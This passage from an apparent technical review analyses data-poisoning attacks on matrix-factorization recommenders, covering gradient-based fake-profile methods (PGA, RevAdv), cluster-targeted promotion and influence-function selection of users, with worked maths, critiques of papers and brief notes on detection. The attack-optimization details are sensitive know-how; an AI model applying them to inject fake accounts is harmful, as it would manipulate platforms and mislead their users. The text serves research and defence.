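The nuclear norm $\|M\|_*$ is the sum of the table's singular values, which measure how strongly each independent pattern of taste appears in it. The number of nonzero singular values is the table's rank, which corresponds to the number of latent factors. Limiting the rank directly would make the problem non-convex. Using the nuclear norm instead keeps the problem convex, so training can't get stuck in an inferior local minimum, and still sets many singular values to exactly zero.

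The attack loop is the same, but the optimality condition needs more care, because the nuclear norm has a kink wherever a singular value is zero. The absolute value $|x|$ has the same problem at $x = 0$, where any slope between −1 and 1 is valid. The set of all valid slopes is the subdifferential. At the minimum, the errors on the rated cells, with zeros everywhere else, must form a matrix that equals $\lambda$ times some member of this set. If $M = P S Q^\top$ is the singular value decomposition, with $p_u$ for the row of $P$ that belongs to user $u$ and $q_i$ for the row of $Q$ that belongs to item $i$, then every observed rating satisfies

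$$r_{ui} = p_u^\top\left(S + \lambda I\right)q_i + \lambda w_{ui}.$$

The numbers $w_{ui}$ account for the choice of subgradient where the nuclear norm is not differentiable. They form a matrix that has no singular value above 1 and is orthogonal to the fitted matrix's singular vectors with nonzero singular values.

Li and colleagues differentiate this condition with respect to the fake ratings, again keeping the real users' vectors fixed. A fake user may have fewer ratings than the table has patterns, which leaves that user's vector undetermined, so they add a small penalty to make it unique.

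The paper's formula for the singular values looks doubtful. With everything else held constant, it gives the derivative of the $k$-th singular value with respect to a fake rating as $1/(p_{vk}\,q_{ik})$. In a fully observed table, the derivative of a singular value with respect to a cell is the product $p_{vk}\,q_{ik}$, not its reciprocal. The reciprocal is largest when the fake user barely contributes to the pattern, which is when the rating should matter least. An error here might not ruin the attack, since a search can still make progress with a poor gradient, but it makes the paper's description of its attacks as "near-optimal" hard to accept for this version.

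Training is also slower because it repeatedly decomposes the whole table, so Li and colleagues used only 1,000 users and 1,700 films. That made a table of 1.7 million cells, compared with 3.7 billion for their full MovieLens data. The results followed the same pattern as in the larger MF experiments.

Theorists had already studied how much manipulators can disturb such models. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2011), in *Matrix completion with column manipulation*, note that standard methods for filling in a table can give arbitrarily bad results if even one user's column is corrupt. Their remedy combines a trimming step with the nuclear norm and a second penalty on whole columns. They allow a corrupt column to contain anything, whereas PGA's fake users rate a few films within a fixed range. Wang and Xu (2012), in *Stability of Matrix Factorization for Collaborative Filtering*, bounded the prediction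 error of matrix factorization under manipulation, both for the whole table and for individual users. Li and colleagues object that this analysis assumes training finds the best possible factors, which it rarely does.

### Results on MovieLens

The main experiments use MovieLens-20M, which has 20 million ratings of 27,000 films from 138,000 users. Li and colleagues compare PGA with a uniform attack, in which fake users rate random films at random. They also test their disguised variant.

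PGA changed predictions the most relative to the clean model, the disguised variant slightly less, and the uniform attack the least. PGA and its variant also raised the target film's average predicted rating more than the uniform attack did. In the demotion tests, the target's average fell from 0.8 to about −0.3 on the scale from −2 to 2, or from roughly 3.8 stars to 2.7. When the attacker also tried to keep the other predictions unchanged, the average fell only to about −0.1.

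The promotion result is weaker than it sounds. A uniform attack does not deliberately rate the target, so almost any attack that does should beat it. One of Li and colleagues' reviewers called the uniform baseline a strawman and asked for one that favors the target film. Lam and Riedl's bots would have met that request. Without such a comparison, we cannot tell how much of the gain comes from the gradient and how much from giving the target many high ratings.

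The uniform attack is a fairer comparison on overall prediction error, where the filler ratings do have a gradient. For this goal, the same reviewer saw little difference until fake users made up 10 or even 15 percent of profiles. The attack probably needs so many because the average film already has about 740 ratings. An attack size of 10 percent means 13,800 accounts, which at 25 ratings each add only about 13 ratings per film. Most of the damage probably falls on obscure films, for the same reason as in the one-factor example. The reviewer also asked whether anyone could insert that many accounts in practice. After the authors replied, the reviewer agreed that worst-case attacks are worth studying, but maintained that the most powerful attacks need only minimal capabilities.

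Li and colleagues report average ratings and not recommendation lists, so their paper leaves open how many people would have seen the target film. Fang and colleagues measured this with their own version of PGA, on Amazon ratings of digital music from 8,844 users, for ten randomly chosen targets:

| Attack size | Fake users | HR@10 under PGA |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0 | 0.2% |
| 0.3% | 27 | 1.1% |
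| 0.5% | 44 | 9.5% |
| 1% | 88 | 18.0% |
| 3% | 265 | 36.8% |
| 5% | 442 | 57.0% |

Items in this dataset have fewer than six ratings on average, so even the smallest attack gives a typical target several times as many fake ratings as real ones. These large gains with random fillers agree with the one-factor example and show how vulnerable a random item is in a sparse catalogue. The hit ratio does not count near misses, which may explain the ninefold jump between 27 and 44 accounts.

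### Aiming at one group of users

In the one-factor example, raters differ only in the size of one number. With more factors, it also matters which users have rated the item. Shams and Leith (2024), in *Evaluating Impact of User-Cluster Targeted Attacks in Matrix Factorisation Recommenders*, study an attacker who wants to reach one group of like-minded users. They sort users into four clusters by their latent factors, and their recommender predicts the same ratings for everyone in a cluster.

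They chose a simple attack that involves no optimization because they read earlier work as showing that more sophisticated attacks had only a small advantage over it. Each fake user gives the target 5 stars and rates filler items that the chosen cluster likes more than the other clusters do, with ratings close to the chosen cluster's averages. The attacker therefore needs to know each item's average rating in each cluster. At least 90 percent of the fake users ended up in the chosen cluster.

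To see how the attack spreads, Shams and Leith update one set of factors at a time. When they update only the user factors, the real users' vectors do not change, because each depends only on that user's own ratings and on item factors that stay fixed. The attack can work only by shifting the cluster's center, the average of its members. Even with twice as many fake users as real ones in the cluster, the shift closed less than 30 percent of the gap between the target's predicted rating and 5 stars. The prediction never reached 4 stars, their threshold for a likely recommendation.

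Updating only the item factors has a much larger effect. Suppose that $m$ fake users all have the cluster's vector $c$ and give the target 5 stars, and let $A$ be the matrix from the gradient formula before they arrive. Shams and Leith prove that the target's vector then moves by a positive multiple of $A^{-1}c$. Working out that multiple gives a compact result:

$$\text{share of the gap closed} = \frac{m s}{1 + m s}, \qquad s = c^\top A^{-1} c.$$

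The number $s$ is large when the existing ratings only weakly constrain the item's vector along the cluster's direction. For Ana and her two fake lookalikes, $s$ is $5/6$ and the formula gives 62.5 percent, which raises her prediction from 2.50 to 4.06, as before.

If all $N$ real ratings come from the target cluster and $\lambda$ is small, the share closed is approximately $m/(N+m)$, the fake users' share of the item's ratings. Shams and Leith's experiments follow this pattern. They generated 250 users per cluster from MovieLens and Goodreads data, added 100 fake ratings, and varied the number of real ones. The outcomes below were the same for films and books.

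| Real ratings per fake rating | Gap closed, by the approximation | At least 4 stars after the attack, if the real raters are in the target cluster | At least 4 stars after the attack, if the real raters are in the other three clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 95% | yes | yes |
| 0.5 | 67% | yes | yes |
| 1 | 50% | yes | yes |
| 1.75 | 36% | no | yes |
| 2.5 | 29% | no | yes |

(In the last column, the ratio applies to each of the other three clusters separately, and the approximation does not apply.)

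Ratings from the other clusters gave almost no protection. Even with 750 of them against 100 fake ratings, the attack closed more than 95 percent of the gap in the target cluster. To see why, suppose the target cluster has the vector (1, 1), $\lambda = 1$, and the attacker adds ten fake users. The attack closes 1 percent of the gap if the item has 1,000 real ratings from the target cluster, but 91 percent if those ratings come from a cluster with the vector (1, 0), because ratings from that cluster fix the item's first factor but don't constrain its second.

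This weakness may be smaller in an ordinary recommender. If a third cluster with the vector (0, 1) adds another 1,000 ratings, the same ten fake users close only 2 percent of the gap, even though nobody in the target cluster has rated the item. Shams and Leith consider ratings from one other cluster at a time in their proof, and their experiments have three other clusters in a space of ten factors, so the ratings leave most directions uncovered. Individual users vary more than cluster averages do, so the raters of a popular item probably cover many more directions.

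The attack's strength depends less on the total number of users than on how many have rated the target item. When Shams and Leith enlarged the target cluster from 250 to 1,000 users without adding ratings of the target, the attack remained about as strong. Items with few ratings can therefore be vulnerable even on a large service.

The attack is hard to confine to one cluster because every cluster's prediction uses the same item vector. In the MovieLens data, the other three clusters' vectors each have a cosine similarity of about 0.6 with the target cluster's, where 1 would mean the same direction. The target item's predicted rating rose in all of them. Shams and Leith conclude that a simple attack can target a cluster precisely, but they concede that it did not stay focused in this experiment. The spread was smaller when the real ratings came from the other clusters, since those ratings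 limited how much the item's predicted rating changed for their own users. The spread helps an attacker who wants as many recommendations as possible, but it is a drawback for one who wants to escape notice outside the target group.

Shams and Leith also tested two neural models. One fed their user and item vectors into a small neural network instead of multiplying them, and the other was a deep model that takes an inner product at the end. In both, as in matrix factorization, updating the item vectors spread the attack across clusters. Updating only the user vectors had little effect. Shams and Leith suggest that operators update item vectors less often and watch for sudden changes in them. *Attack Detection Using Item Vector Shift in Matrix Factorisation Recommenders* (Shams and Leith, 2023) had already proposed detecting attacks from such shifts.

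These experiments also help assess PGA's approximation, which keeps the real users' factors fixed. Shams and Leith expect those factors to move only modestly in a full retraining, because the target is just one of the many items a user has rated. When they retrained both user and item factors on MovieLens-100K, the attack still spread to other clusters and still weakened as the target cluster supplied more real ratings. This supports the approximation for a single promoted item, but the approximation is less safe for an attack on the whole system, which changes many items that each user has rated.

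## Differentiating through the recommender's training

PGA holds the users' factors constant, so it cannot identify which filler items help the target in a promotion attack. In 2020, Tang and colleagues argued that shortcuts of this kind gave all earlier optimized attacks inexact gradients and made them weaker than they could have been. They computed the exact gradient by differentiating through the surrogate's entire training run. Later papers call their attack RevAdv or AIA.

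### Two routes from a fake click to the attacker's loss

A recommender can use a fake rating directly when it makes a prediction, as a nearest-neighbour method does, or the rating can change the parameters that the recommender learns. The chain rule gives one term for each route:

$$\frac{d\mathcal{L}_{\text{atk}}}{d\tilde R} = \underbrace{\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{atk}}}{\partial \tilde R}}_{\text{direct part}} + \underbrace{\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{atk}}}{\partial \theta^*}\cdot\frac{d\theta^*}{d\tilde R}}_{\text{training part}}.$$

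The direct part measures how the loss changes with the fake ratings when the trained parameters $\theta^*$ are held fixed. The training part measures how the loss changes because the fake ratings change $\theta^*$.

For WRMF trained by gradient descent, the direct part is zero because the model's prediction, $x_u^\top y_i$, contains no ratings. Ratings enter only the training loss, as the values that the predictions should match. Editing the fake clicks while keeping the trained factors fixed would therefore change no predictions. Tang and colleagues point out that this holds for most models that learn a vector for each user and item, so the attacker needs the training part to get any gradient.

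### Reversing the training run

Gradient descent starts from parameters $\theta_0$ and takes $L$ steps of size $\alpha$:

$$\theta_l = \theta_{l-1} - \alpha\,\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}}\big(R,\tilde R;\theta_{l-1}\big), \qquad l = 1,\dots,L.$$

The fake ratings influence every step. The exact method therefore stores the parameters from each step, computes the attacker's loss at the end, and works backward. Write $g_l$ for the sensitivity of the attacker's loss to the parameters after step $l$, and $H_{l-1}$ for the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss at $\theta_{l-1}$. The final sensitivity $g_L$ is the ordinary gradient of $\mathcal{L}_{\text{atk}}$ at $\theta_L$. The earlier ones follow from

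$$g_{l-1} = \left(I - \alpha H_{l-1}\right) g_l,$$

and each step adds its share to the gradient for the fake ratings:

$$\frac{d\mathcal{L}_{\text{atk}}}{d\tilde R} = -\alpha \sum_{l=1}^{L} \left[\frac{\partial^2 \mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}}}{\partial \tilde R\,\partial\theta}\right]_{\theta_{l-1}} g_l.$$

The mixed derivative in brackets describes how a fake rating changes the direction of one training step. In WRMF, raising the entry for fake user $v$ and item $i$ moves the item's factors $y_i$ in the direction of $z_v$ and the fake user's factors $z_v$ in the direction of $y_i$. The recursion then carries these shifts to the rest of the model.

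The exact gradient captures the effect of filler items on the target, which takes two training steps to appear. When a fake user clicks a filler, one step changes the fake user's factors. This changes how the next step updates the target's factors, because the same fake user also clicked the target. An attacker who differentiates through only the last step of WRMF's training misses this effect, as PGA does.

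With $m$ parameters, storing their values from all $L$ training steps takes $O(Lm)$ memory, whereas ordinary training keeps only the latest values. According to Tang and colleagues, each update of the fake users also takes $O(Lm)$ extra time. The attacker doesn't have to write out the $m \times m$ matrix $H$, because automatic differentiation, the standard tool for training neural networks, can compute its product with a vector directly.

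For a model with 1,300 users and items and 16 factors each, storing a hundred training steps takes about two million numbers, which is trivial. The experiments also use check-in data with some 27,000 users and venues. With 128 factors each, a hundred steps would take about 350 million numbers, or 1.4 gigabytes. Automatic differentiation usually has to store intermediate results too.

### How many steps matter

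The simplest way to save memory is to stop the backward pass early. Unrolling only the last $\tau$ steps cuts the extra time and memory to $O(\tau m)$, though the surrogate still has to train for all $L$ steps. The resulting error in the gradient depends on how quickly the effect of earlier steps fades during training.

Take the item from the one-factor example, with $A = 11$ and a fake user whose factor is 2, and hold the users' factors still. With a step size of 0.025, each training step multiplies the previous value of the item's factor by $1 - 0.05 \times 11 = 0.45$. An extra point of fake rating adds $0.05 \times 2 = 0.1$ to the factor at every step, and 55 percent of that addition disappears at the next step. Summing over all steps gives

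$$0.1\left(1 + 0.45 + 0.45^2 + \dots\right) = \frac{0.1}{0.55} = \frac{2}{11},$$

which is exactly the value that the optimality condition gave. Now compare an obscure item with one real rater and one fake rater, both with a factor of 1, so that $A = 3$.

| Steps unrolled | Estimated influence, item with $A = 11$ | Estimated influence, item with $A = 3$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.050 |
| 2 | 0.145 | 0.093 |
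| 5 | 0.178 | 0.185 |
| 20 | 0.182 | 0.320 |
| All | 0.182 | 0.333 |

The fake rating moves the obscure item's factor almost twice as far, but an attacker who unrolls only one or two training steps would conclude the opposite, because truncation underestimates changes that the model learns slowly. The contrast between items would be smaller in WRMF, where even obscure items have many zeros to learn from.

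The example also shows that, near a well-behaved minimum, unrolling a long training run gives the same answer as differentiating the optimality conditions of all the parameters together, because the sum $\alpha\sum_k (I - \alpha H)^k$ approaches $H^{-1}$. If training has converged, an attacker could in principle solve the linear system given by the differentiated conditions instead of unrolling, and store only the final parameters.

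### The synthetic test

Tang and colleagues tested the exact gradient on synthetic clicks from 900 normal users on 300 items, with 88 percent of the user-item pairs empty. They added 100 fake users and attacked a 16-factor WRMF model trained for 100 steps. The attack updated the fake users 50 times in each of five runs with different random starts. They trained the model with Adam, a variant of gradient descent that averages past gradients, so the backward pass has to go through those averages as well.

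Unrolling all 100 steps gave the target an HR@10 of 0.568. Unrolling only 5 steps gave 0.368, or 65 percent as much. Both are far above 0.033, the average for an item in a catalogue of 300. The attack hardly changed how well the model recommended items that real users had chosen, so an operator who monitored only accuracy would have seen little wrong.

The test supports unrolling more steps for WRMF, but under conditions that favor the attacker. The attack size is 11 percent, about ten times that of most later comparisons, and the attacker's model is identical to the victim's. The authors caution that the 65 percent figure could differ for other data and models. They also did not run PGA's gradient on this dataset, so the test does not measure how much an attacker loses by holding the users' factors fixed.

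### A surrogate that takes the data as input

The other shortcut is to choose a surrogate for which the direct part of the gradient is not zero. The attacker can then use that part alone and skip the backward pass through training, with almost no extra time or memory needed.

Tang and colleagues use an item autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it. The input for item $i$ is its column of the table, which contains the clicks of real and fake users. An encoder turns the column into a short vector, which serves as the item's latent factors, and a decoder turns that vector into predicted scores for all users. In the synthetic test, the layers between input and output have 64, 32 and 64 units. Because fake clicks are part of the input, changing one changes the predictions even if the network's weights stay fixed.

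The direct part does not capture how filler clicks affect the target. With fixed weights, an item's scores depend only on the clicks on that item, so a click on a filler changes the filler's scores but not the target's. Under the softmax objective, the direct part can show whether a filler click would raise or lower a competing item's scores, but the benefit of drawing the target towards new users comes entirely through training.

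This may explain why using the direct part alone gave a weaker attack in the synthetic test, while adding many unrolled steps made it much stronger. Yet unrolling all 100 steps was not the best setting. The authors suspect that an imprecise gradient helps the search escape poor solutions. Another possible reason is that the recursion can amplify the contributions of early steps. In directions where the training loss curves downward, the factor $I - \alpha H$ is greater than 1, so these contributions grow with each step. A factor of 1.05 per step multiplies a contribution by about 130 over 100 steps. The resulting derivative can be correct for a tiny change in the fake ratings but still poorly predict the effect of a whole click.

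### What earlier attacks left out

Tang and colleagues write that all four earlier studies they examined had "completely ignored" the training part. This is too strong.

The PGA formulas show that Li and colleagues differentiate the fitted item factors and drop only the changes in the users' factors. Fang and colleagues do the same in their 2020 attack. Both gradients belong to the training part under the critique's definition, in which $\theta$ includes the item factors.

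The disagreement comes from a change of bookkeeping. Later in the paper, Tang and colleagues consider WRMF trained by alternating least squares and substitute the least-squares formula for the item factors into the predictions. Leaving out the click weights, the scores of all users for item $i$ become

$$\hat r_i = Z\left(Z^\top Z + \lambda I\right)^{-1} Z^\top r_i,$$

where $Z$ stacks the factors of real and fake users and $r_i$ is the item's column of clicks. The clicks now appear in the prediction formula, so differentiating it with $Z$ held constant counts as a direct part. The derivative is $x_u^\top A_i^{-1} z_v$, with the sum inside $A_i$ running over all users. This is the expression that PGA uses. The same quantity is thus a direct part or a piece of the training part, depending on whether one counts the item factors as parameters. The substantive criticism is that $Z$ also depends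 on the fake clicks, and on that point the paper is right.

The description fits the other two studies even less well. *Poisoning Attacks to Graph-Based Recommender Systems* (Fang, Gong and colleagues, 2018) attacks a recommender that has no trained factors, so there is no training part to ignore. The recommender ranks items by how often a random walk over the graph of ratings visits them, and the attack differentiates those visiting probabilities by solving a linear system.

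Christakopoulou and Banerjee (2018), in *Adversarial Recommendation*, estimate the gradient by trial. They change the fake ratings $F$ slightly in $K$ directions $D_1, \dots, D_K$, refit the recommender each time, and combine the changes in the attacker's loss $f$:

$$\nabla f(F) \approx \frac{1}{\epsilon}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(f(F + \epsilon D_k) - f(F)\big)\,D_k.$$

Each evaluation includes retraining, so the estimate reflects how the trained factors respond. But the directions are the patterns in the singular value decomposition of the current fake ratings, so before the attack clips the result to the allowed range, an update can only strengthen or weaken patterns that the fake profiles already contain. A matrix of 100 fake users and 300 items has 30,000 entries but at most 100 such patterns. Testing them takes up to 101 refits per update, though starting each refit from the previous solution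 makes it faster.

### Exact gradients and whole clicks

An exact gradient is exact only for the relaxed problem, in which a click can be a fraction. *Uplift Modeling for Target User Attacks on Recommender Systems* (2024) describes converting the result to discrete interactions as a standard final step in gradient attacks. Tang and colleagues apply a threshold after each update, which discards most of the information about the gradient's magnitude, so a gradient that takes less compute produces the same fake users if it selects the same entries. Truncating the gradient computation does harm when it changes which entries pass the threshold, as it could with the two items in the table. Many entries can also flip in one update, whereas the gradient measures the effect of a small change in each entry with the others held fixed.

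In the synthetic test, WRMF gives an observed click a weight of 20 and an empty cell a weight of 1, so adding a click changes both the value and its weight. A gradient doesn't capture the change in weight because the weight jumps from 1 to 20 instead of changing continuously.

Suppose that an item has one factor, that the real users and $\lambda$ contribute 100 to $A$ and 40 to the right-hand side of the least-squares formula, and that a fake user has a factor of 1. If the fake user hasn't clicked the item, the item's factor is $40/101$, or 0.396. The gradient predicts that a click would add $1/101$, or about 0.01. The click actually raises the factor to $60/120 = 0.5$, an increase of 0.104, which is about ten times the prediction. For removing the click, the gradient predicts a fall of 0.167, but the actual fall is 0.104. The gradient therefore underestimates the effect of adding a click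 and overestimates the effect of removing one, which may partly explain why a threshold as low as 0.2 worked best.

### Whether exactness still pays

The computation needed to retrain the surrogate and differentiate through it has remained a concern. *Towards Robust Recommendation* (2024), a review, calls the attack by Tang and colleagues the classic two-level method and notes that such methods need substantial computation. *Shilling Recommender Systems by Generating Side-feature-aware Fake User Profiles* (2025) trains a network to generate fake profiles and reduces the computation in two ways. The full version retrains the surrogate after each batch of fake users but unrolls only one step. The version that needs less computation freezes the surrogate across batches and takes several update steps on it. Its gradient differs from the one full retraining would give, but the results were comparable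 and the computation fell substantially. This surrogate is a neural network that takes ratings and user attributes as input, so the finding may not carry over to WRMF, which gives no gradient without unrolling.

Xie and colleagues recently compared PGA and RevAdv as attacks on the matrix factorization model WRMF, using three datasets, an attack size of 1 percent and five target items. The last two columns show their hit ratios converted to numbers of real users.

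| Data | HR@20, no attack | HR@20, PGA | HR@20, RevAdv | Users gained, PGA | Users gained, RevAdv |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-1M | 6.14% | 6.72% | 7.43% | 35 | 78 |
| Gowalla | 1.19% | 1.28% | 1.35% | 12 | 21 |
| Amazon-book | 0.162% | 0.179% | 0.182% | 9 | 11 |

On MovieLens, RevAdv gained more than twice as many users as PGA. On Amazon-book, it gained only about one or two more users than PGA with 526 fake accounts, which is close to the variation between runs. Against two of the four other recommenders tested on the Amazon data, RevAdv did no better than PGA. PGA also has a different objective and picks its filler items at random, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of any one difference between the methods.

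The RevAdv in such comparisons may not be the exact method either. On real check-in data, Tang and colleagues unrolled only a tenth of the steps, and for the autoencoder this mostly helped no more than using the direct part of the gradient alone. Xie and colleagues count one forward and one backward pass for the gradient when they estimate the attack's computation, which would not cover a long unrolled run. With that amount of computation the attack is practical, taking 465 seconds on one graphics processor for MovieLens-1M.

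Newer gradient attacks have made gains by changing the objective. In Xie and colleagues' overview of attacks, RevAdv is the only one whose main contribution is a better gradient. When they added their own search for the worst nearby model, RevAdv took 4 percent more time and its hit ratio on WRMF rose from 7.4 to 7.8 percent. The gain was larger, from 3.3 to 4.3 percent, on a recommender that the surrogate did not match.

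*Shilling Black-box Recommender Systems by Learning to Generate Fake User Profiles* (2022) trains a generator of fake profiles and reports that it beats the attack by Tang and colleagues by a large margin with each of three surrogates. For MF models, including the main effects of training in the gradient seems worthwhile, especially the effect of fillers on the target. The evidence for unrolling every training step still comes mostly from the synthetic test.

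## Choosing which real users to optimize for with influence functions

An attacker can also strengthen an attack by changing which users' recommendations it optimizes. Fang and colleagues use an influence function to choose a few hundred real users, then compute the attacker's loss over those users instead of all real users. The choice only determines whose recommendation lists count while the attacker designs the fake profiles. The attacker does not fake, copy or alter the chosen users' accounts.

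Fang and colleagues call this the S-attack, after the set $\mathcal{S}$ of chosen users. It keeps their sigmoid loss and the penalty $\eta\|w_v\|_1$ on the fake user's ratings, but sums the sigmoid terms only over the users in $\mathcal{S}$, which gives the loss $\mathcal{L}_{\mathcal{S}}$.

By default, $\mathcal{S}$, the set of real users the attack optimizes for, has 400 members, which is 3.5 percent of the real users in the Yelp data and 4.5 percent in the Amazon music data. The idea of using only some users comes from work on image classifiers and other models, where dropping training examples that contribute little can improve the result. Fang and colleagues look for the users most responsible for the target item's predicted ratings before the attack. They still measure success over all real users.

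Other attacks apply influence functions to the fake data itself. *Practical Data Poisoning Attack against Next-Item Recommendation* (2020) estimates how injected behavior would change recommendations without retraining the model. *Precision Profile Pollution Attack on Sequential Recommenders via Influence Function* (2024) uses them to choose which items to put in poisoned sequences.

### From one reweighted rating to a score for each user

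An influence function estimates how a trained model would change if one training example disappeared. Write the MF training loss as an average over the $|\mathcal{E}|$ known ratings, with $\ell_{kj}$ for the loss on user $k$'s rating of item $j$ and $\theta$ for all the latent factors. Now give that one rating some extra weight $\zeta$. At the new optimum $\theta_\zeta$ the gradient is still zero:

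$$\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}}(\theta_\zeta) + \zeta\,\nabla \ell_{kj}(\theta_\zeta) = 0.$$

Differentiating this condition with respect to $\zeta$, at $\zeta = 0$, gives

$$H\,\frac{d\theta_\zeta}{d\zeta} + \nabla \ell_{kj}(\theta^*) = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{d\theta_\zeta}{d\zeta} = -H^{-1}\nabla \ell_{kj}(\theta^*),$$

where the Hessian $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. Removing the rating amounts to setting $\zeta = -1/|\mathcal{E}|$. If the optimum moves in a straight line over that distance, real user $o$'s predicted rating of the target changes by

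$$\Phi_{kj,o} \approx \frac{1}{|\mathcal{E}|}\,\nabla \hat r_{ot}^\top\, H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell_{kj}.$$

Unlike PGA's gradient, this formula lets all the factors move, including those of real users.

Fang and colleagues turn these estimates into a score for each user by adding up absolute values, first over everyone whose prediction changes and then over all the ratings that user $k$ has given:

$$\pi(k,t) = \sum_{j\in\Omega_k}\sum_{o\in\mathcal{U}} \left|\Phi_{kj,o}\right|, \qquad F(\mathcal{S},t) = \sum_{k\in\mathcal{S}} \pi(k,t).$$

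Here $\Omega_k$ is the set of items that user $k$ has rated. The S-attack picks the 400 users with the highest $\pi$.

Because the score sums absolute values, it can overstate a user's influence. Suppose that removing one of a user's ratings would raise every prediction for the target by 0.3 stars, and removing another would lower every prediction by 0.3. Removing both would change nothing to first order, but together they add 0.6 stars per prediction to the user's score. The score also grows with every rating a user has given, so it favors people who rate a lot.

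A user can score highly without having rated the target, because their ratings of other items shape their own factors and therefore their predicted rating for the target. Most of the chosen users must be of this kind, since the average business in the Yelp data has only 20 ratings. Users who did rate the target probably score highest, because their ratings directly affect its factors and therefore everyone's predicted ratings for it. But these users can never count towards the hit ratio, because the recommender only recommends items a user hasn't rated.

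### The top 400 and the 63 percent guarantee

Fang and colleagues describe choosing the best set of users as NP-hard. They prove that $F$ is submodular, meaning that adding a user to a set increases $F$ by no more than adding the same user to a smaller set inside it would. By a standard theorem, picking users greedily one at a time then achieves at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63 percent, of the best possible value of $F$.

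The guarantee is true but unnecessary, because $F$ is a plain sum. Each user adds exactly $\pi(k,t)$ to any set, so taking the 400 highest-scoring users gives the exact optimum. The greedy algorithm recomputes the scores after every pick, but under this definition they never change. The hardness result that the paper cites concerns the spread of influence through social networks, where one person's contribution depends on whom others have already reached.

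The selection problem would be difficult if $F$ measured the actual effect of removing a whole group. Suppose the item from the one-factor example has three raters and $\lambda = 1$. Dan has a factor of 1 and gave the item 3 stars, Eve also has a factor of 1 and gave it 4, and Finn has a factor of 2 and gave it 5. The least-squares formula gives the item a factor of $17/7$, or about 2.43. With the users' factors held fixed, the influence formula estimates that removing user $k$ changes the item's factor by $-x_k e_k/7$, where $e_k$ is the user's rating minus the predicted rating. Refitting the item without the removed users gives the actual changes.

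| Removed | Estimated change in the item's factor | Actual change |
|---|---|---|
| Dan | −0.08 | −0.10 |
| Eve | −0.22 | −0.26 |
| Finn | −0.04 | −0.10 |
| Dan and Eve | −0.31 | −0.43 |
| Dan and Finn | −0.12 | −0.43 |
| Eve and Finn | −0.27 | **−0.93** |

Removing Eve and Finn has more than twice the effect of removing Dan and Eve, the most influential pair according to the summed estimates. Finn's estimate is low because the model already predicts his rating well, at 4.86 stars. But his large factor strongly constrains the item's factor, so removing him increases the effect of removing anyone else.

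Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Most Influential Subset Selection*, prove that this kind of failure can happen even in ordinary linear regression. Removing several similar examples together can have a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects, and removing two examples can have a smaller effect than removing just one of them. They find that refitting the model and recomputing the scores after each removal helps. In the example, this procedure removes Eve first. The new estimates are −0.14 for Dan and −0.22 for Finn, so it then chooses the right pair.

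*Finding Most Influential Sets* (Konrad and Kuschnig, 2026) solves the problem exactly for removal effects on a single regression coefficient. Its algorithm gives examples like Finn a bonus for the stability they provide, and adjusts the bonus until the selected set stops changing. It finds Eve and Finn in its second round. The exact result does not apply directly to the S-attack, because each item has 64 factors and its raters' factors would change too.

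A better solution to the removal problem might not improve the attack, because $F$ concerns how predictions would change if real users were removed, whereas the hit ratio depends on recommendation lists after fake users are added. Neither the submodularity proof nor the 63 percent guarantee bounds the hit ratio.

### Why the Hessian has no inverse

The influence formula uses $H^{-1}$, which does not exist for MF. With two latent factors, for example, each user and item is an arrow in the plane. Rotating all the arrows together preserves their lengths and the angles between them, so every inner product and the penalty on the factors' size stay the same. The training loss is therefore constant along this rotation, which gives $H$ an eigenvalue of zero.

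The size penalty rules out other changes. *Recommendations with Sparse Comparison Data* (2025) explains that, in a related model, any invertible matrix can be applied to the user factors without changing a prediction if the item factors compensate. A suitable penalty prevents stretching one set of factors while shrinking the other, but it still allows rotations. Li, Lu and colleagues (2016) prove in *Symmetry, Saddle Points, and Global Optimization Landscape of Nonconvex Matrix Factorization* that such symmetries always create flat directions in the Hessian at a stationary point. In a simplified factorization with $d$ factors, they count $d(d-1)/2$ of these directions at the minimum. For the 64 factors that Fang and colleagues use, this gives 2,016 flat directions among about 2.35 million parameters for the Yelp data.

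Influence functions are difficult to apply to MF because its minima are not strict. Each minimum belongs to a continuous family of rotated copies. The non-convexity of MF is a smaller obstacle. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) calls it a misconception that influence functions only work for convex losses. The classical derivation works at any strict local minimum and predicts how that minimum moves.

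The flat directions from rotation have no effect on predictions. For example, Ana has factors (2, 1) and film B has factors (1.5, 1.0). A small rotation moves Ana's factors in the direction (−1, 2) and the film's in the direction (−1, 1.5). Ana's movement changes her predicted rating at a rate of $-1\times1.5 + 2\times1 = 0.5$, and the film's changes it at a rate of $2\times(-1) + 1\times1.5 = -0.5$, so they cancel. The gradient of a prediction therefore has no component along a rotation. Neither does the gradient of a rating's squared error, because it is a multiple of that prediction's gradient.

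This allows the attacker to replace the inverse with something that does exist. Let $h_m$ be the eigenvalues of $H$ and $q_m$ the corresponding directions. Adding a small number $\delta$ to every eigenvalue, a technique called damping, gives

$$\Phi_{kj,o} \approx \frac{1}{|\mathcal{E}|}\sum_m \frac{\left(\nabla \hat r_{ot}^\top q_m\right)\left(q_m^\top \nabla \ell_{kj}\right)}{h_m + \delta}.$$

For the rotations, the numerator is zero, so these terms vanish for any $\delta$. For the other directions, the result is close to the undamped one if $\delta$ is much smaller than $h_m$. The pseudo-inverse leaves the flat directions out of the sum and sets $\delta$ to zero. *TLXML* (Mitsuka, Golestan and colleagues, 2025) defines influence this way for models whose training data cannot determine all their parameters.

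Damping is the usual remedy in deep learning, according to *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025), and it also helps when training stops before reaching a minimum. But it can distort the estimates if $\delta$ is too large. The loss is an average over 504,713 Yelp ratings, so an item like the one rated by Dan, Eve and Finn has a curvature of only $2\times7/504{,}713$, or about 0.00003. A damping of $10^{-6}$ would shrink its estimated influence by about 3 percent, and a damping of $10^{-4}$ by almost 80 percent. More generally, *Steering by Influence* (2026) describes damped influence as the exact answer to a different problem, in which retraining also has to stay close to the original parameters and predictions. Fang and colleagues do not give a damping value or explain how they handle the inverse.

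### How accurate the estimates are, and what they take to compute

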